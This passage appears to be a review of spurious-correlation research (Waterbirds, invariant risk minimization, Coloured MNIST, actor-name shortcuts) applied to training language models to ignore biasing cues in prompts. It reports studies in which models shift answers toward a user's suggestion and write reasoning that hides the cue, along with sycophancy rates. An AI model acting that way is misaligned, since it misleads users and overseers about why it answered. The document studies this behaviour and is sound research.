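# Robustness-accuracy trade-offs in spurious-correlation research and their lessons for training language models to ignore biasing prompt cues

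## Spurious features, invariance and the cost of ignoring a cue

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph. Developers usually build one by *ordinary training* (empirical risk minimization), which adjusts a model to minimize its average error over a large set of labelled examples. This rewards every pattern that predicts the label in those examples, including patterns that hold only there, which researchers call spurious correlations. Machine learning researchers have spent years on methods that make classifiers ignore spurious correlations, but some of those methods also discarded useful signal. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face a version of the same problem. A user's guess at an answer can sway a model, so developers train models to ignore the guess, even though it is sometimes right.

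### Core and spurious features

A *core feature* is a part of the input whose relation to the correct label holds across settings. A *spurious feature*, or unstable feature, also predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. An *environment* is a setting or data source with its own relation between the spurious feature and the label. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a spurious feature, so it works in training but fails when that relation changes.

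Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. They trained a network to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The bird is the core feature, and the background is spurious because most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network labelled every training image correctly and reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The higher figure is *in-distribution accuracy*, measured on new data drawn in the same way as the training data. The lower one is a *shifted accuracy*, measured on data where the relation between spurious feature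 and label has changed. The network was partly classifying backgrounds, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

Text features are harder to sort. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two that earlier researchers had treated as spurious. One is the director's name in a film review. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves a positive review positive. The other is negation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who wrote sentences for a widely used dataset often produced contradictions by negating the sentence they were given, so words like "not" and "never" predict the label "contradiction". But deleting "not" from a contradicting sentence usually removes the contradiction.

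Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases using two probabilities from causal theory. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. A negation word scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model needs it to do the task but has to read it together with the words around it.

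A word can also predict a label without affecting it, as Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy set of reviews. The reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and a number α sets the strength of that tendency. A share (1+α)/4 of the reviews praise pizza and an equal share pan sushi, while (1−α)/4 pan pizza and (1−α)/4 praise sushi. A review that mentions "pizza" therefore has a probability of (1+α)/2 of being positive, which is 80% when α is 0.6. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any one review does not change its sentiment, and among other reviewers α could be negative, which would reverse the correlation. Nearly every word correlates with some label in this way, so Eisenstein argues that only domain knowledge can identify the correlations that threaten a model's reliability.

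### Cues in prompts

A *cue* is text in a language model's prompt that points to one answer, such as "I think the answer is B". A *correct cue* names the right answer, and a *wrong cue* names a wrong one. The *uncued answer* is the model's answer to the same question without the cue. *Cue reliability* is the share of cases in which the cue is correct. A cue resembles the dish in Eisenstein's reviews in that changing it never changes which answer is correct, but it can still be informative because users often know something about the question.

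*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) examined such cues in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers. When features such as a user's suggested answer were added to multiple-choice questions, the models' answers moved toward the suggestion, and their written reasoning changed to support the new answer without mentioning the suggestion. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a question about an oil spill with no cue, the model reasoned that oil reduces the available nutrients, which supports option A. With a cue for option B, it reasoned that the oil breaks down and nutrients increase. Each explanation is coherent alone, and a reader of the second could not tell that the cue had made the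 difference. When the researchers manually checked GPT-3.5 responses that agreed with a suggested answer, only 4% mentioned the suggestion.

Later models acknowledge cues more often, though the rate depends heavily on the model, the wording and the scoring. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. One cue, which attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, changed the answer in 2,034 cases. In 53.9% of these, a judge model classified the reasoning as openly using the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A looser scoring, which accepted any mention of the professor, gave 97.3% for the same cue.

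Newer systems also follow cues. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), users suggested answers that contradicted the model's own. The users' suggestions were correct on half the questions and wrong on the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

A single cue-following rate mixes errors with corrections. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) therefore measures the two separately. *Harmful-cue following* is the share of questions answered correctly without a cue on which a wrong cue makes the model give the wrong answer it suggests. *Helpful-cue following* is the share of questions answered wrongly without a cue on which a correct cue makes the model answer correctly. Training is *selective* if it lowers harmful-cue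 following much more than helpful-cue following. To meet the paper's threshold, the harmful rate must fall by at least 0.05, and the helpful rate must fall by at most half as much as the harmful rate.

The most direct remedy for a model that follows harmful cues is *consistency training*, which trains the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. Chua and colleagues' bias-augmented version, for example, uses the model's own uncued responses as training targets. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can minimize every such objective by ignoring the cue, whether the cue is right or wrong.

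### Invariance

Consistency training aims at *invariance*, the property that a model's output stays the same when a given feature or cue changes and all else is kept. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition. Let X be the input, f the model that turns an input into a prediction, and Z the feature that should not matter. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else left alone. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

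f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′,

apart from exceptions of probability zero. In a film review, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" should leave the predicted rating as it was. In a prompt, z ranges over "no cue", "cue for A", "cue for B" and so on, and an invariant model gives its uncued answer every time.

This equation doesn't include the correct label, so a model that assigns one label to every input satisfies it. When Veitch and colleagues penalized a model too strongly for depending on negation words, it returned the same label for all inputs, and its accuracy on the worst group of examples fell to zero.

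Veitch and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the data arise, that the invariant model with the lowest training error is also the best invariant model in every environment with the same causal structure and label frequencies. A model that used the feature might do better, because invariance also rules out using anything the feature influences, even where that would help in every environment. For example, suppose a model predicts how helpful readers will find a product review and must be invariant to the review's sentiment. Very enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers do find more helpful, but the invariant model cannot use the extra detail that comes from enthusiasm. But when an association is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious, the part of the input that the feature does not influence contains everything else relevant to the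 label once the feature's value is known. In that case, under some technical conditions, the invariant model also has the best performance in the worst environment.

### How invariance costs accuracy

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) distinguish three reasons a model may lose accuracy when it stops using a spurious feature.

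The simplest reason that ignoring a spurious feature can lower accuracy is that the core features may be too noisy or too coarse to settle the label. Even the best possible model then needs the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, use a bank as their example. An applicant's income may affect whether they repay a loan, while their education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background. If the bank looks at income alone, applicants cannot game its rule by acquiring a certificate, but the bank loses the information that education carries about background. Góis and colleagues split the loss after applicants change their behaviour into a bias term and a term that comes from leaving observable features unused. Ignoring a user's suggestion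 can cause the same kind of loss when the user knows a fact that the model lacks and that nothing else in the prompt supplies.

Enforcing invariance can also damage core features. Joshi and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing from a model's internal representation whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a given feature. They first removed word overlap, the degree to which two sentences share vocabulary, from a model trained on natural language inference. Overlap is a well-known shortcut for predicting that the second sentence follows from the first, but it also combines with word order and grammar to determine meaning. After about 300 rounds, most of the overlap information was gone and task accuracy had dropped sharply. Removing a meaningless "!!" that the researchers had planted in the data, using the same procedure, left task accuracy almost unchanged.

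Finally, when data are limited, many models fit the training examples equally well, and removing a spurious feature can change which one training selects. Khani and Liang prove for linear models that accuracy can therefore fall even when the core features fully determine the label and are unaffected by the removal.

The size of each loss of accuracy depends on the test distribution. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the difference between accuracy on data like those observed and accuracy after a change in the process that generates the data. Losing the information in a spurious feature hurts accuracy where the feature still predicts the label and helps where the relation has reversed. Veitch and colleagues saw both effects when they trained models on product reviews whose sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time,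 then tested them at other rates of agreement. Ordinary training gave better accuracy at 30%, but in one of the two tasks the resulting model did worse than chance at 80%. Models with a suitable penalty for dependence on sentiment were slightly less accurate at 30% but kept their accuracy much better at other rates. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, damage to core features was greatest on examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Khani and Liang show that when removing a feature changes the learned solution, the same removal can help on one test distribution and hurt on another.

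### A worked example with two options

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and it uses Bayes' rule as the standard for how far that opinion should shift the agent's beliefs.

A model answers two-option questions with 60% accuracy and puts its confidence at 60% on every question. The user is right 80% of the time, and the user's errors are independent of the model's. A model that always follows the user scores 80%, and one that always ignores the user scores 60%, so invariance to the user's answer lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the user's reliability falls to 30%, following scores 30% and ignoring still scores 60%, so the same invariance raises accuracy by 30 points.

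Only disagreements matter, since following and ignoring give the same answer when the user names the model's own choice. Let H be the hypothesis that the user's option is correct, and E the event that the user names it. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) (1 − P(H))].

When the model and the user disagree and the model is 60% confident in its own answer, the prior probability that the user's option is correct, P(H), is 0.4. The user names an option with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.2 if it is not. The probability that the user is right is therefore 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, and the model should switch. If the model is instead 90% confident, with accuracy to match, and the user is as reliable as before, P(H) drops to 0.1. The probability that the user is right is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, and the model should keep its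 own answer.

| Cue reliability | Model's confidence and accuracy | Score if it always follows | Score if it always ignores | Probability of the user's option when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 31% |

With two options, the rule is to follow the user when the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. A model that applies this rule can be more accurate than one that always ignores the user or always follows the user. Suppose the model is 60% confident on half the questions and 90% confident on the other half, and is right at those rates, while the user is right 80% of the time on both halves. Always ignoring the user gives 75% accuracy, and always following the user gives 80%. Following the user only on the uncertain half gives 85%.

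The scores for always following and always ignoring do not depend on how the two sets of errors are related. The probabilities under disagreement assume that the errors are independent, and they change if, say, the user and the model tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer. Models are not given these numbers in real conversations, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer was warranted, without assuming that models compute it.

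### When a cue carries no information

Most test questions have more than two options, which changes the point at which a cue becomes worthless. Let there be k options, and let the cue name the correct one with probability r. Suppose also that wrong cues spread evenly, so that each wrong option receives a cue with probability (1−r)/(k−1). A cue for option B then multiplies the odds of B against any other single option by

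r ÷ [(1−r)/(k−1)] = r(k−1)/(1−r).

This factor equals 1 exactly when r(k−1) = 1−r, which simplifies to r = 1/k. At that reliability, the cue doesn't change any of the probabilities. The threshold is 50% for two options and 25% for four. In Eisenstein's reviews, this threshold corresponds to α = 0, where the dish predicts nothing.

On a question with k options, a cue that is right more than 1/k of the time is evidence for the option it names, even if it is usually wrong. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models adopted its answer more often as the figure rose. Many questions in their benchmark have ten options. On those, a source that is right 20% of the time more than doubles the odds of the option it names against each alternative, though that may still be far too little to overturn a confident answer. A cue that is right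 less than 1/k of the time is evidence against the option it names. In the two-option example with the user who is right 30% of the time, always choosing the opposite of the suggestion would score 70%, better than the 60% from ignoring it.

The assumption that wrong cues are spread evenly across the wrong options matters, because without it a cue with reliability 1/k can still be informative. Suppose users facing four options are right 25% of the time and otherwise always pick the same tempting wrong answer. Their reliability is 1/k, yet when they suggest any option except that one, they are certain to be correct.

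Ignoring the cue is the cautious choice when a developer can assume nothing about users' reliability. In the two-option example, a model that ignores the user scores 60% however reliable the user is. When reliability is 1/k, here 50%, the cue carries no information, so no policy can beat 60%. Ignoring the cue therefore gives the best guaranteed accuracy, in line with Veitch and colleagues' result on the worst environment. A developer who knows that most users are right more often than chance has less reason to settle for that guarantee.

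Every training set fixes a cue's reliability, the share of cues that are correct, even if no one chose it. Chua and colleagues pointed each training cue at a randomly selected option because they wanted the model's reasoning to be "uncorrelated from the bias, not anti-correlated". Random selection among k options gives a reliability of 1/k, at which a model loses nothing by ignoring the cue. In the training set of Gupta and colleagues, 239 of 1,213 cues were correct, about 20%, which is slightly below the 25% threshold for a four-option question. Tests of consistency training have usually used only wrong cues, which sets reliability to zero. On such tests, a model that ignores correct suggestions gets the same score as one that can tell them from wrong ones.

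## Invariant risk minimization, from coloured digits to actor names

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method for developers who do not know in advance which features are spurious. They supply examples from several environments and record which environment each came from. The method is designed to discard any feature whose relation to the label changes between environments.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes the method and illustrates it with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can learn to classify the landscape instead of the animal, as happened with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% in another, then pasture predicts "cow" in both countries but with different strength, which is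 a sign that the relation may not hold elsewhere. Developers usually discard this information when they pool and shuffle their data.

A numerical example from the same paper shows this instability in a trained model. A quantity Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments. A linear model that predicts Y from both X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1), which is about 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. A model that predicts Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. Ordinary training produces the first model because X₂ is so close to Y. But a new environment could set X₂ to any value without changing Y, so the first model's error there could be arbitrarily large.

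Training a model to do well in its worst environment instead of on average does not solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, it amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. In this example, the model still relies on X₂ under every such weighting.

### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into a set of numbers, and the classifier w turns those numbers into a prediction. The whole model is w∘Φ, meaning Φ first and then w. Write R_e for the model's average loss, a measure of its error, in environment e. The objective is to

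minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that w minimizes R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

The first line is ordinary training, summed over environments. The constraint holds if separate developers, each training the best possible classifier on Φ with data from one environment, could all choose the same w. If Φ recorded the landscape, the developer with 90% of cows on pasture would rely on the landscape more than the developer with 80%, so the constraint rules out that Φ.

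For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that inputs with the same value of Φ have the same average label in every environment. Unlike the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, this condition compares statistics across datasets, so developers do not have to edit inputs or name the spurious feature, but they do need environments where the spurious relation varies while the core relation stays the same.

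The full objective is hard to solve because it has two levels: each candidate Φ sets off a separate search for the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ outputs the prediction directly, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies this output. The derivative measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the outputs have the best scale for that environment. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. With λ at zero, IRMv1 is ordinary training, and higher values trade some fit to the training data for more invariance.

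### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so digit shape, the core feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour, the spurious feature, agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

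*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two bits, shape and colour, so the penalty can be worked out by hand. If the label, shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a predictor that outputs c times the colour has a derivative of c(c − 0.6) in the first training environment and c(c − 0.8) in the second. Both derivatives are zero only when c = 0, and at the compromise c = 0.7 they are 0.07 and −0.07. A predictor that outputs c times the shape has a derivative of c(c − 0.5) in both environments, which is zero at c = 0.5. A large λ therefore pushes the model away from colour and towards shape.

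Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies, with means over ten runs for the trained models:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ordinary training's in the training environments and 49.8 points higher at test. Even an ideal invariant model loses some accuracy by ignoring colour. Following the colour scores 85% on average in the training environments, 10 points more than following the shape. (Ordinary training exceeded 85%, presumably because the network memorized some of the randomly flipped labels.) At test the colour is wrong 90% of the time, so someone who knew this could pick the opposite class and score 90%, 15 points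 more than the ideal invariant model. Using the shape as well would not improve on 90%, because the reversed colour is the stronger evidence whenever the two disagree.

More generally, suppose the colour agrees with the label in a share q of images. Someone who knew q could reach an accuracy of 75%, q or 1 − q, whichever is largest. Ignoring the colour therefore loses no accuracy when q is between 25% and 75%, but the loss rises to 25 points when q is 0% or 100%. Nothing in the training data indicates that the relation will reverse at test, so a method trained only on those data cannot exploit the reversal. Methods that keep the colour and relearn how it relates to the label from a few test examples can.

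The published IRM result also relied partly on the test environment for model selection. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM with many random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the comparison with random settings for both methods and squared error as the loss, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. However, a developer who picked the run that did best on the training environments would have got a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

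Testing in a single environment can also be misleading. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested models in 19 environments, where the rate at which colour disagreed with the label ranged from 5% to 95%. Ordinary training averaged 49.2% accuracy, with a gap of 90.7 points between its best and worst environments. IRMv1 averaged 67.1% with a gap of 3.4 points, and training it on smaller batches improved these figures to 68.3% and 2.0 points. The variant IRM-Game beat IRMv1 and another variant in the usual test environment, but came last of the three in environments where colour disagreed with the label less than 40% of the time.

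The advantage disappeared on PACS and VLCS, two image benchmarks with no added spurious colour. IRMv1 averaged 68.9% and 62.7%, against 70.0% and 63.2% for ordinary training.

### Why IRM often misses the invariant solution

One reason is that there may be too few training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data with core features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable features, whose relation to the label varies. For linear models, they find that if there are more training environments than unstable features, then outside degenerate cases every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint relies on core features alone. With as many environments as unstable features, or fewer, some solutions satisfy the constraint while using unstable features. These have a lower training error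 than the best invariant model, so a perfect optimizer would return one of them.

Unstable features can pass the test by compensating for each other. Suppose feature A averages 1 for positive examples in the first training environment and 2 in the second, while feature B averages 2 and then 1. Negative examples have the opposite signs, and the noise is the same throughout. Either feature alone would need a different weight in each environment, but the sum A + B averages 3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a third environment where A averages −1 and B averages −2, that classifier would be wrong on most examples. Adding the third environment to the training data would show that the sum is unstable.

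Coloured MNIST has one unstable feature and two training environments, which is enough environments to meet the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than environments. They also prove that a model can satisfy the constraint using only unstable features, and that it can make fewer errors than the invariant model when those features predict the label strongly enough.

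For non-linear models, more environments may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only core features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. In training it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal invariant model, and its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, its predictions match those of an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the unstable relations are strongly reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a model exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but it does not show how often training would find it.

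IRMv1 has a further weakness, because its penalty checks less than the full constraint requires. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this on a version of the two-bit task in which the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. They compare ordinary training, the full objective and a scalar version, which IRMv1 becomes as λ grows without limit. The table gives the loss (half the squared error), so lower is better.

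| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three predictors all predict the class that the shape indicates, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. The full objective works as intended, with a slightly higher training loss and a much lower test loss than ordinary training. The scalar version has the highest test loss of the three, because it relies on colour even more than ordinary training does.

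The flaw is that opposite errors can cancel in the penalty. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the scalar version outputs 0.956. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, it outputs 0.294. The average labels for these two cases in the first training environment are 0.946 and 0.385, so the first output is slightly too high and the second too low. Making all outputs larger would increase the first error and reduce the second. These effects balance, so the derivative is zero. The same happens in the second training environment and even at test, where the average labels are 0 and 0.976. The full constraint applies to each case separately, and it rules out this predictor because the average label in each case differs between environments.

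Adding more environments does not fix this if the colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them, because the scalar version keeps the same solution. Raising λ makes the model rely more on colour, since it moves the model from ordinary training towards the scalar solution. The effect was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, where IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

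Kamath and colleagues identify two problems with the full objective as well. Several invariant predictors may exist, and the one with the lowest loss in training may have a higher loss elsewhere. The objective is fragile when data are finite, because random variation makes even a stable relation look slightly different in each sample. In one calculation, they shifted the rates of disagreement in three training environments by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling variation. The scalar version had found the shape-based predictor, but after the shift it returned the predictor that always outputs zero.

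*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which two environments contain enough information to identify the stable feature, a combination of a few inputs hidden among many. An exhaustive search finds this feature from a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can find it if a form of sparse recovery is intractable, as the proof assumes. This is a worst-case result, and the paper lists conditions under which fast methods work. It places Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds roughly among the tractable cases because their spurious signal is simple and varies strongly.

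The same paper finds that how much environments differ matters more than how many there are. If the spurious relation has the same strength in every environment, then in the paper's main model no amount of data can separate it from the core relation. If the strength varies, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the variation, so doubling the variation cuts that number to a quarter. In a simulation, a method identified 20% of the stable features when the paper's measure of variation was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6.

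### Planted and natural shortcuts in text

Results on text were mixed before 2026. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a large benchmark. In natural language inference, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but more when researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

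Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments in the second way. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. Any difference between ordinary training and IRM therefore came from the objective. The tasks were to judge whether readers found a book review helpful, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their descriptions.

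The researchers created a shortcut for each task in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word that depended on the label. In a book review, for example, they put "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they inserted nothing and selected examples so that an existing property, such as the length of an article, matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. The shifted test reversed each shortcut completely.

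| Task | Source of the shortcut | In-distribution accuracy, ordinary → IRM | Shifted accuracy, ordinary → IRM | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Label | 81.4% → 75.8% | 11.7% → 67.2% | 9% |
| Book reviews | Hidden variable | 86.9% → 83.3% | 50.1% → 63.8% | 21% |
| Book reviews | Selection | 84.3% → 78.8% | 54.4% → 72.1% | 24% |
| News topics | Label | 81.0% → 76.9% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 10% |
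| News topics | Hidden variable | 86.2% → 74.5% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 20% |
| News topics | Selection | 92.6% → 88.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 36% |
| Film genres | Label | 81.2% → 79.0% | 14.7% → 72.8% | 4% |
| Film genres | Hidden variable | 74.0% → 71.8% | 62.2% → 69.1% | 24% |
| Film genres | Selection | 79.4% → 71.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% | 14% |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points of in-distribution accuracy and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points of shifted accuracy. The last column, calculated from the other figures, roughly estimates the share of shifted texts in a mixture of in-distribution and shifted texts above which IRM would be more accurate overall. For film genres with a label-based shortcut, that share is 4%. For news topics with a selection effect, it is more than a third, even when the shortcut is fully reversed in the shifted texts, and a milder shift would raise it.

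These experiments met the conditions that IRM needs. The shortcut's strength varied between environments by design, and when Grunenwald and colleagues made it the same in both, IRM behaved like ordinary training. They also kept the class proportions the same in every environment. If romances had made up half of one environment and a tenth of another, the best prediction for the same description would have differed between the two, and IRM would have penalised an accurate classifier. Finally, they fixed λ at 100 because that value gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on shifted data in 31 of 48 trial settings, so the tuning relied on knowledge of the shift, as it did with Coloured MNIST.

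The next test used a correlation that already exists in the data. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each with a profession and a binary gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, every biography went against the pattern. They flipped 25% of the training labels because the classifiers could otherwise have relied on professional vocabulary without needing gender. They also raised λ to 1,000.

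Over ten pairs of professions, mean shifted accuracy rose from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five most distinct pairs (58.4% to 85.3%). Models with ordinary training relied more on gender when the two professions' biographies differed less in other ways. On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

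### Actor names that carry meaning

The word "moon" inserted into a book review has no bearing on what the review means, so a model can safely ignore it. An actor's name is different, because a language model may have learned associations with it before the classifier was trained. Grunenwald and colleagues studied this case with ActorCorr, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler". It matched Freeman to positive reviews and Sandler to negative ones 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

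At test, each review appeared in three versions: clean, with its original text; correlated, with the actor who matched its sentiment; and anti-correlated, with the other actor. These are the accuracies for ordinary training and for IRM with λ at 100:

| Version of the review | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Correlated | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Anti-correlated | 57.4% | 67.1% |

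IRM made accuracy much less dependent on the name, cutting the spread between the best and worst versions from 29.6 points to 5.5. But it gained 9.7 points on misleading names and lost 14.4 on helpful ones. Among reviews with a planted name, IRM would therefore be more accurate than ordinary training only if the name matched the sentiment less than about 40% of the time. Even at 50%, where the name carries no information and ignoring it should not reduce accuracy, IRM would score 69.9%, against 72.2% for ordinary training.

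IRM was 4.3 points less accurate on the clean reviews, which contain no planted name, so part of its loss cannot come from giving up the planted cue. The penalty must also have weakened the model's use of other words. This is plausibly because DistilBERT represents the actors' names partly through the same numbers that it uses to represent praise and criticism, so a linear classifier cannot ignore the names without losing some information about sentiment. Joshi and colleagues saw similar damage when they removed word overlap from a model's representation. A model that ignored the names and kept the clean accuracy of ordinary training would score 75.9% on all three versions.

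A weaker penalty lowers accuracy less but also removes less of the model's sensitivity to a misleading name. Grunenwald and colleagues measure this sensitivity as the accuracy on clean reviews minus the accuracy on anti-correlated ones, calculated for each class and then averaged. A sensitivity of 0.146 means that the wrong actor's name lowers accuracy by 14.6 points on average. Shifted accuracy here pools the three versions of the test reviews. The last column of the table is a further calculation from their figures, which averages the absolute values of the two class effects.

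| λ | Shifted accuracy | Sensitivity | Effect on negative reviews | Effect on positive reviews | Average size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 73.9% | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.08 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 0.061 | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 0.049 | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.10 |

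Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut sensitivity from 0.146 to 0.049 but also cut shifted accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%. The small advantage of λ = 10 over ordinary training is within the variation between the three training runs.

Grunenwald and colleagues warn against reading the lowest sensitivity, 0.049 at λ = 100, as near-perfect invariance, because it averages effects on the two classes that can cancel. At that penalty, putting Morgan Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good film. If the direction of the effects is ignored, the model was least sensitive at λ = 75, and raising the penalty to 100 made it more sensitive again. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one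 penalty suppresses these associations at different rates.

The best penalty also depends on how common the shortcut is. When 10% of the training reviews contained a planted name, λ = 10 gave the highest shifted accuracy, at 74.1%. When 25% did, the ordinarily trained model was much more sensitive to the names (0.291), and a stronger penalty was worthwhile. Setting λ to 50 reduced sensitivity to 0.115 and raised shifted accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. Both class effects shrank but remained positive.

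## Removing earrings and identity terms from the input

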